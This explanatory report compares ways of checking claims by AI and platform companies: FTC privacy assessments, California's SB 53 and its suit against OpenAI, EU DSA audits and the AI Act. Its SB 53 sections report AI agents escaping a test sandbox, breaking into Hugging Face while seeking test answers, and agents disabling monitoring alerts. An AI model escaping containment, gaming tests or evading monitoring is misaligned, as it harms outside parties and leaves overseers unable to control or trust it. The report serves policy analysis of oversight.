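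ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA* reports that the FTC's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic also concerns METR, which investigates safety incidents for AI companies. If so, an outside evaluator's files could help prove that a developer's claim was false. But the FTC's first case against OpenAI or Anthropic would probably end in an order with no fine, unless a specific rule applied. States can often seek penalties immediately, and several have sued OpenAI.

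### Facebook's privacy assessments

FTC orders sometimes require a company to hire an outside assessor. In November 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private and then repeatedly sharing it or making it public. The settlement, which took effect in August 2012, included no fine. It banned further false statements about privacy and required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an outside professional assess it every two years for 20 years.

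Facebook chose and paid the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), with the FTC's approval. Facebook's management described its privacy controls and said they worked. PwC examined them and gave an opinion on whether they were effective. Facebook had to send the FTC the first assessment, but later ones only if the FTC asked for them.

While the order was in force, the researcher Aleksandr Kogan ran a personality quiz on Facebook. About 270,000 people installed his app, which also collected information about their friends. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, and Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people might be affected. Facebook learned about the transfer from a newspaper report in December 2015. PwC still concluded, in its assessment for the two years to February 2017, that Facebook's controls provided reasonable assurance of privacy.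 The scandal broke in March 2018 because of a whistleblower and journalists.

PwC could have tested whether Facebook checked what app developers did with the data they collected, though it could not have seen Kogan hand over the data, because that happened outside Facebook's systems. The FTC later alleged that Facebook gave developers access without screening them and enforced its policies inconsistently. An assessor can miss such weaknesses if it checks only whether the company follows the procedures management describes. Megan Gray, a privacy lawyer, argued in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018) that these assessments were much weaker than the audits people took them for.

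PwC did find one related problem. In November 2018 *The New York Times* reported that PwC's 2013 assessment had found only limited evidence that Facebook checked how phone makers handled its users' data. The public version of the report omitted this finding. The FTC could read the full version but took no public action at the time, so PwC's poor testing explains only part of the failure.

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year, mainly for violating the 2012 order. The assessments had not exposed Facebook's later false statements about privacy, but the order made it possible to fine the company for them. On the same day, the SEC, which needed no earlier order, fined Facebook $100 million for telling investors that misuse of data was only a possibility when it knew misuse had already happened.

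The 2019 Facebook settlement also changed how the assessor works. The assessor must gather facts, draw samples and run tests independently, and may not rely primarily on what management says. It reports every quarter to a committee of independent directors, and the FTC can remove the assessor. Misleading the assessor violates the order and can bring Facebook another fine. For a claimed 99% refusal rate, similar terms would require an auditor to choose its own sample of test logs and rescore them, not just ask staff whether they had followed the testing procedure.

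In May 2023 the FTC said that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme of Meta, formerly Facebook. The FTC considered them serious enough to pose substantial risks to the public and proposed tighter restrictions. Meta called the proposal a political stunt. The new terms may explain some of the difference from PwC's favourable reports, but the assessor also started work after a $5 billion fine and a worldwide scandal, when everyone involved had reason to look harder.

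## California's frontier AI law and the lawsuits against OpenAI

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, lets the state fine a company for its first false claim about catastrophic risk from AI, which the FTC can rarely do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It does not require anyone outside the company to check such claims.

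### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A dangerous model that took less computing to train falls outside the law. Most duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year from 2027. It must consider whether outsiders can verify which companies are covered, which no outsider can do under New York City's hiring law.

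A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must address ten topics, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, responds to them and uses third parties to assess risks. The developer decides what the framework says on each topic. It may also change the framework at any time, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

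With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require an audit, so a developer may report that no outside evaluators were involved. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the unredacted text for five years, which at least preserves evidence for an investigator.

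The developer must also report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
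- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

California's law bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also bars large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim can still break the law.

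Only the Attorney General can sue for a violation. The penalty for each violation depends on its severity, up to $1 million, but the law doesn't specify how to count violations. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause.

The good-faith exception applies to statements, not conduct. If a large developer fails to follow its own framework, the state can seek a fine even if the company honestly believed it was complying. This distinction matters in the first public dispute under the law.

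### How lawmakers narrowed the bill

Initial proposals would have mandated third-party audits and a "kill switch" for some AI systems, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, but the law contains neither. Amendments made further concessions, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. They limited the framework requirement to large developers and required only a less demanding transparency report from smaller ones. They also added the good-faith exception, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, and narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to incidents that actually cause harm.

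Dropping audits and lowering the penalty both weaken deterrence, and the effects multiply. If audits raise the chance of detection from 0.1 to 0.6, as in the earlier examples, a lie would cost a developer $6 million on average under a $10 million cap with audits, but only $100,000 under a $1 million cap without them. The version with audits and the higher cap still wouldn't deter a lie worth $20 million to the developer, but it would deter one worth $5 million.

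The narrower definition of an incident also reduced the information developers must report. If a model escapes from a test but hurts nobody, the developer may not have to report it, even though such near misses could warn a regulator before anyone gets hurt.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework requires extra safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have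 released the model without those safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. OpenAI said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release.

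Under the Midas Project's reading, the state would have to prove only that the safeguards were missing, whereas under OpenAI's reading it would have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI's defence was that it did not need the safeguards. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, but acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure it and relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a good reason to suspect that the later model had long-range autonomy, but it isn't proof, because a benchmark can measure something different from what the framework means by autonomy.

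The state could also argue that OpenAI made a false statement when it said it was complying with SB 53. The ambiguity also helps OpenAI here, because a company that misreads an unclear sentence may have done so in good faith. But OpenAI wrote the sentence, interpreted it and ran the tests that determined whether it applied. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks, and adding one would give developers a reason to write them clearly.

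An auditor could have checked whether the safeguards existed and independently tested the model's autonomy. Before the release, it might also have asked what the framework meant, but it could not have decided that itself. Gujarat's auditors never faced this problem because the law set the pollution limit at 150 milligrams, which plants could not reinterpret.

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the law's minimum requirements are low because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. A developer that wants to avoid such disputes can therefore promise less. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* includes the objection that companies may find it safer not to discuss catastrophic risk at all. SB 53 prevents complete silence by requiring frameworks and risk summaries, but developers can still make vague claims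 in them, and the threat of fines can encourage this.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The second dispute concerns a damaging break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to City & State PA (2026). The models ran as agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction, in a sandbox, a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. Agents got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

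California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the state's complaint, lists about 17,600 hostile actions, or nearly five a minute. According to the state, OpenAI has said it found out days later, when Hugging Face told it.

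Hugging Face concluded that OpenAI's agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). In a report on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents had also compromised parts of its own research systems. It promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important.

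It isn't clear that SB 53 required OpenAI to report the intrusion. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and no published account puts the damage near $1 billion, so the first three categories of incident probably don't apply. The fourth might, if the agents deceived OpenAI to escape its controls and so showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The exclusion for tests probably wouldn't help OpenAI, because it was testing the agents' ability to hack, not their willingness to deceive their developer. But it's debatable whether the risk was "materially" higher, even though OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

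State officials responded before any court did. Fifteen states jointly demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama issued a subpoena in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and sued on 16 November.

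### The statements California calls misleading

In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about how safely it tests models. No court has ruled on the allegations. According to the state, OpenAI gave assurances that:

- it ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight
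- it monitored its models robustly
- its sandboxes were secure enough to stop models from breaking out and causing damage

The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. It also accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies, including, according to Headwaters Wire, a promise of continuous monitoring in the Preparedness Framework. If the state can prove that OpenAI broke this promise, the same facts could support a claim under SB 53 that it failed to follow its framework.

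The state could disprove some of these assurances more easily than others. If OpenAI promised constant oversight, the fact that it learned of a two-and-a-half-day attack from the victim is strong evidence against that claim. "Robust" monitoring is harder to disprove, because a generally robust system can still miss one attack. The list above paraphrases the state's description, and the outcome may depend on OpenAI's exact words and when it used them. An assurance that was accurate at first could have become misleading once the warning signs appeared.

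Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI itself. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. He also cites an OpenAI research report, published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Some of the rest comes from outside the company. Hugging Face detected the attack, and the state says unnamed third parties, along with OpenAI, identified similar incidents.

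OpenAI's candour has therefore helped the state sue it. If OpenAI had published less, Bonta would have had less to quote, and other companies may decide to publish less as a result. A legal duty to report incidents weakens that incentive because companies can then be punished for staying silent too, but the amendments to SB 53 removed many incidents from that duty.

### More than 80 incidents and 27 disclosures

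California alleges that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. NPR reports that the total of more than 80 also exceeds the number outside researchers had found.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that briefly reached a website it shouldn't have might count the same as the attack on Hugging Face. The gap also doesn't prove deception, because OpenAI may have discovered some incidents after its public disclosures, and leaving an incident out is misleading only if the company implied that its list was complete. To prove deception, the state needs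 to know when OpenAI discovered each incident and what it was telling the public at the time.

California and OpenAI disagree about whether OpenAI is providing that information. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. According to NPR, the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to.

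The subpoena fight shows that an investigation can only partly replace an audit. The investigation obtained information that voluntary transparency hadn't, because OpenAI told the state the total number of incidents, more than 80, which it had not disclosed to the public. But the state began asking only after a serious incident, and six weeks after the subpoena it still lacked the details. When Bonta announced the suit, his office asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. An auditor with regular access to OpenAI's incident logs could have counted the incidents as they happened, though only if OpenAI had recorded them.

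### Why the state turned to older laws

The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. "Unlawful" can include a breach of another statute, so the state could still use a violation of SB 53 to support its claim. SB 53 expressly preserves duties and remedies under the older laws.

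| Legal ground | What the state has to show | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, false statement | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the framework, outside the good-faith exception | Up to $1 million per violation |
| SB 53, broken framework | A large developer didn't follow its own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Unfair Competition Law | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | $2,500 per violation for each defendant, return of money, loss of profits, court orders |
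| Public nuisance | Conduct that interferes with the rights of a community or a considerable number of people | A court order to end the nuisance |

The older laws suit the facts better in some respects. SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could argue that an assurance about ordinary test security falls outside the ban on false statements. The Unfair Competition Law has neither that threshold nor an exception like SB 53's. California could win its nuisance claim even if all of OpenAI's assurances were accurate, because the claim is that the potential harm of unsafe testing to businesses, institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value.

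The main disadvantage is the small penalty. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the total at $2,500 per violation would be $400,000. One defendant would have to commit 400 violations to owe as much as a single maximum fine under SB 53. If the court instead counted each misled customer as a violation, 100,000 customers would mean $250 million per defendant.

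The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could matter more than the fines. But a court would have to decide how much of OpenAI's profit came from unsafe testing or misleading assurances. That would be much harder than calculating the profit on a contract that a company won by falsely claiming a 99% refusal rate.

Private groups as well as the Attorney General can sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties. Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents involving several developers' models, including a false report to the Philadelphia police.

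### OpenAI's reply and what a court could order

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have admitted similar failures, in which their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. Pusateri's objection to suing only OpenAI is fair, and it may also help the company argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. But it doesn't answer the allegation about misleading statements, because a company that promises constant oversight has to provide it whether or not its competitors do.

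The court order that California wants may be the most important part of the case. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments. If a judge grants the order, the Attorney General's office would probably need an outside assessor with access to OpenAI's systems to check compliance, since it has struggled to get even a full list of past incidents. In Facebook's case, the FTC had to rewrite the assessor's terms after years of favourable reports, so a California judge would do well to require from the start that the assessor run its own tests.

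Other states have sued OpenAI over its public product, ChatGPT. Florida sued on 1 June, more than a month before the intrusion, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names Altman personally as well as five OpenAI entities. According to Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks*, the state alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings and deceived users about the chatbot's dangers. By November, at least eight states had sued over harm they blame on it, including dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide.

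Florida's claim that OpenAI suppressed warnings is more serious than a claim that it exaggerated, and depends even more on internal evidence. To prove it, the state needs the warnings and proof of who read them. An outside test of ChatGPT could show that it gives dangerous answers, but not that anyone at OpenAI knew this and hid it.

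## European Union audits of platforms and checks on AI models

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) combines a compulsory yearly audit with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. California, by contrast, can fine a developer for a false claim but doesn't require anyone to check it, and New York City requires an audit but barely enforces the requirement. The DSA covers online platforms, including the algorithms that choose what their users see. AI models fall under a separate EU law, the AI Act, which leaves most of the checking to companies but lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, test the most capable models itself.

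### How a platform audit works

The audit duty in Article 37 of the DSA applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. At least once a year, each must hire an outside auditor at its own expense to assess whether it complied with the law. The auditor checks each of the platform's duties, which range from narrow ones, such as confirming receipt of a report of illegal content, to very broad ones, such as assessing "systemic risks" to elections or public health.

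The platform chooses its auditor, but the auditor may not sell it related services in the 12 months before or after the audit, audit it for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result. These limits remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the platform still pays the auditor, an arrangement that worked very badly in Gujarat.

Holznagel (2025) explains in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that the auditor has a right to all relevant data, including data about algorithms, and must have the technical skill to use it. In practice, access can still be incomplete. FTI Consulting, the first auditor of the social media platform X, reported in X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) that it collected less evidence in some areas because X considered some information commercially or legally privileged.

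Auditors weigh three risks when planning an audit, which *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) lists from a draft of the detailed audit rules. Inherent risk is the chance that the service breaches a duty, control risk is the chance that the platform's own checks miss the breach, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. If these are 20%, 50% and 30%, an undetected breach remains in 3% of cases. The law sets no such figure. It requires "a reasonable level of assurance", according to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), and FTI took this to mean a level of comfort short of a guarantee.

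The auditor reaches a conclusion on each duty and gives an overall opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a deadline, according to Article 37 as quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023).

The platform then has a month to respond in writing. It can refuse a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any alternative measures. According to X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), the company repaired a faulty route to its contact forms but rejected a recommendation to enforce its rules consistently on all accounts, including those with checkmarks or large followings. It argued that the law requires it to consider context.

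The Commission and a national regulator receive the audit report, and the platform must publish it within three months of receiving it, with sensitive details removed if necessary. The auditor can't impose penalties, but the Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of turnover for breaching its duties and up to 1% for giving incorrect or misleading answers to the Commission's questions.

### What the first two rounds found

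KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the auditors' conclusions in the first two rounds of audits. KPMG also audits platforms, so it has an interest in the audit system's reputation, but anyone can check its figures against the published reports.

| | First round, published in 2024 | Second round, published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
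| Conclusions on individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

In the second round, 19 of the 23 platforms still received a negative overall opinion. Only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive opinion, and Snapchat's was positive with comments. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. Two other services, Temu and XNXX, had not published a report by December 2025.

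The overall opinion is a poor measure of how well a platform complies, because one failure is enough to make it negative. A platform with 75 duties and an independent 1% chance of failing each would have a 53% chance of a negative overall opinion. The conclusions on individual duties are more informative. Platforms most often failed the duty to tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how they can challenge the decision. Auditors gave 43% of platforms a negative conclusion on this duty, up from 15% a year earlier.

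KPMG describes the overall trend as steady improvement. Some of the improvement may be real, since platforms had a year to fix problems auditors had identified. But the second round included four new platforms, and the percentages in the table appear to leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If so, the share of negative conclusions can fall when an auditor declines to judge a duty that it would otherwise have judged negatively.

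### Complaints about the audits

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). Critics mainly complain that these accounting firms avoided the difficult judgements.

An auditor has to interpret the DSA before it can assess compliance, because the law uses words such as "timely" and "frequently" without defining them. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation, so in its audit of Facebook it copied the text of the law as its criteria and added Meta's own definitions where Meta had supplied them. Holznagel found no instance in which EY called one of these definitions inadequate. Meta had decided, for example, that a user "frequently" posts illegal content after seven infringements in a year, and that the first sanction is a 24-hour block. Holznagel considers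 this generous to offenders, but notes that the public learned of the definition only because of the audit.

He also criticises how little the auditors tested. EY described inspecting "a submission" to check whether Facebook confirms receipt of reports about illegal content. One successful submission is almost no evidence of how often the system fails. Even 100 successful submissions would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

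The auditors were just as cautious about algorithms. EY stated in its YouTube audit that it gave no opinion or assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of algorithmic systems, and KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements in their reports. On systemic risks, most auditors checked whether the platform had a documented procedure for assessing them, not whether it had identified the right risks. KPMG found that negative conclusions on the rules for recommender systems fell to zero in the second round. Those rules require platforms to explain the systems and offer an option that doesn't use profiling, so the finding does not show that the systems are safe.

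The most damaging practice is that auditors give no conclusion on duties the Commission is already investigating. EY gave none on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok, reasoning that the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen. The European Contact Group, a coalition of large audit firms, had recommended this approach in many cases. Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

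Holznagel argues that Article 37 contains no such exception, and he seems to be right that the reasoning doesn't justify silence. An auditor can never be sure that nobody else holds contrary evidence, but it could limit its conclusion to the evidence it examined, as FTI did when it stated that its audit of X did not prejudge any proceedings. Under the accounting firms' approach, the duties most likely to have been breached go unaudited because they are under investigation, so enforcement replaces audits when the two could reinforce each other under the DSA.

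### X's two audits and the €120 million fine

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million. The Commission had never before found a platform in breach of the DSA, according to AP's *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (2025). By then, X had gone through two yearly audits, but only the first had examined the duties at issue.

In 2024, X's auditor, FTI, was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on systemic risk duties, even though the Commission was investigating X's compliance with them. X rejected FTI's recommendations on those duties, citing the investigation, and replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the European Contact Group. Of the 19 platforms audited in both rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

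*X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), by X's new auditor BDO, gave no conclusion on ten provisions under investigation. Another 14 had not been triggered that year, so BDO checked only how X planned to handle them. Its conclusions on the remaining 51 were all positive or positive with comments. These provisions included duties on transparency reports and the protection of minors that FTI had judged X to be breaching a year earlier. X may have improved, since it had promised to add missing information to its transparency reports, but BDO may also have been more lenient.

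BDO nevertheless labelled its overall opinion "negative" because it could not judge the ten provisions. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram had the same problem but gave no overall opinion. Readers can't tell from the word "negative" alone whether an auditor found a breach or could not judge compliance.

The fine covered three failings:

| Duty | FTI in 2024 | BDO in 2025 | Commission in December 2025 |
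|---|---|---|---|
| Not deceiving users through design | Negative, because X had no proper process for spotting manipulative design | No conclusion | Breach, because "verified" checkmarks misled users about who was behind an account |
| Keeping a searchable public archive of advertisements | Positive on its contents, positive with comments on the rest | No conclusion | Breach, because the archive was hard to search and incomplete |
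| Giving researchers access to public data | Positive | No conclusion | Breach, because X rejected or delayed applications and banned automated collection |

FTI therefore reached the same result as the Commission on one of the three duties. Even on that duty, FTI's summary criticised X's procedures without mentioning the checkmarks. Of the Commission's three findings, the one on checkmarks is the closest to a penalty for a false claim, because X told users that accounts were "verified" after greatly weakening the verification process.

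FTI noticed serious problems with X's advertising archive but didn't treat them as a breach, concluding "positive with comments". When it tried to use the archive's legally required interface for automated searches, it got an error message. It also found the search results too difficult for an average user. In its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), the European Commission quotes both observations against X and says the failed test alone points to non-compliance.

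FTI also concluded that the archive contained the required information. A researcher at the French institute ISC-PIF had already tested the archive from outside, using 31,362 advertisements that X had shown to 151 users in France. In a random sample of 250, only 58% appeared in the archive. Checking an archive against an independent list in this way is one solution to the completeness problem described earlier.

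X cited its favourable audit conclusions in its defence. The Commission replied that it uses the audit to inform its supervision but isn't bound by the conclusions. It also rejected X's argument that the audit showed the law was open to several reasonable interpretations. Where BDO reached no conclusion on a duty, the audit was not evidence that X had complied with it.

The Commission used the auditors' work as supporting evidence but relied mostly on its own work. Its staff tested the archive and found, for example, that they could get reports in 15 seconds by bypassing a deliberate 200-second delay. The audit can't have prompted the case, because the Commission opened proceedings in December 2023 and sent X preliminary findings on all three breaches in July 2024, six weeks before FTI finished. Despite those findings, FTI reached a positive conclusion on researchers' access.

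The Commission still uses audits, however. It ordered X to submit a plan for fixing the archive and researchers' access, including an independent audit of whether the fixes work. X must name the auditors and their methods. X had 90 working days to address these two breaches and 60 to say what it would do about the checkmarks, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. This audit could be more useful than the yearly one because the Commission has already explained what compliance requires.

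The €120 million fine on X is more than a hundred times California's maximum for a single violation, but large fines require investigations, which take time. KPMG counted 58 formal requests for information by January 2026, which had led to 15 investigations. Three of these had ended, two with binding promises from the platform and one with the fine on X.

### Self-assessment and notified bodies under the AI Act

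The AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to go through conformity assessment, the EU's usual method for product safety. A company must show that its system meets the legal requirements before selling it. The Act does not require a yearly audit. High-risk systems include AI for listed uses such as hiring, education, credit scoring and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices and lifts.

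For nearly all the listed uses, the developer assesses its own compliance. It checks its quality-management system, compares its technical documentation with the law's requirements and confirms that it developed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity. No outsider has to check the declaration before the product goes on sale, although national authorities can investigate later. A hiring tool that needs an outside bias audit in New York City can therefore enter the EU market with only the developer's own assessment.

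Some AI systems must be assessed by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out conformity assessments. The developer of a biometric system, such as face recognition, needs one if it hasn't fully applied EU-approved technical standards or if no such standards exist. If it has fully applied them, it may do the assessment itself. Where a product such as a medical device already needs an outside check, the organisation that performs it also checks that the product meets the AI requirements.

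For a biometric system, the notified body reviews the developer's quality-management system and technical documentation, and can examine the training and test data. If the body isn't satisfied with the developer's tests, it can run its own. It can demand access to the trained model only after other ways of verifying compliance have proved insufficient. A certificate for a biometric system lasts up to four years, and the body can suspend or withdraw it. The developer generally chooses and pays the notified body, much as a platform chooses and pays its auditor.

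Under the AI Act, a company that gives a notified body or a national authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information faces a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaching the main duties on high-risk systems is €15 million or 3%. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts in each case.

None of this has been tested in practice yet. Amendments in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, largely because the technical standards were late.

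### Outside evaluators and the Commission's own tests

The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied to new models since August 2025. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, including by simulating attacks, and must reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

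The commitment to involve outsiders in the testing comes from a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, not from the AI Act itself. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code. Those that refuse to sign it, as Meta did, must show compliance another way.

Under the Code's safety chapter, developers must have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They must give these evaluators enough access, information and time. There are two exceptions:

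- The model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.
- The developer has searched for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to find one. It must then take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception is realistic, since few organisations can do this work, but it also gives developers less reason to search hard for an evaluator. The Code requires an external evaluation rather than an audit, because the evaluators only test the model and nobody outside the company has to determine whether the developer followed its safety framework.

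The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents and information from a developer. Under Article 92, it can also evaluate a model itself when the information it received isn't enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by issuing an alert. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing, and it can require access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means.

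If the AI Office doubted a claimed refusal rate of 99%, it could ask for the test logs and have its own experts choose new requests to run on the same version of the model. It would not have to rely on an evaluator the developer had selected or go to court to get access. If it found a serious problem, it could require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

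Fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The grounds include breaching the rules, refusing access for an evaluation, and supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The ground on false information appears alongside the duty to answer the Commission's requests, so it probably doesn't cover a false figure in an advertisement, which would fall under consumer law.

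These fines satisfy Becker's condition fairly easily for a large developer. With a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, so a false answer that earns €20 million is unprofitable if the chance of detection exceeds about 7%. If a developer's turnover is below about €670 million, the maximum fine is less than €20 million, and even certain detection would not deter the same false answer unless the developer also lost the gain.

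By early December 2026, these powers had been in force for four months. The Commission took almost two years to fine X after opening proceedings. At that pace, a case opened on the day the powers took effect would end in the summer of 2028.

### A public report or a regulator's own test

| | DSA, large platforms | AI Act, high-risk systems | AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | A private auditor, every year | Mostly the developer, sometimes a notified body | The developer and, under the Code, external evaluators; the Commission if it chooses |
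| What the public sees | The audit report and the platform's response, with redactions | A declaration of conformity | At most a summary of the developer's safety report |
| Highest fine for breaching these duties | 6% of turnover | €15 million or 3% | €15 million or 3% |

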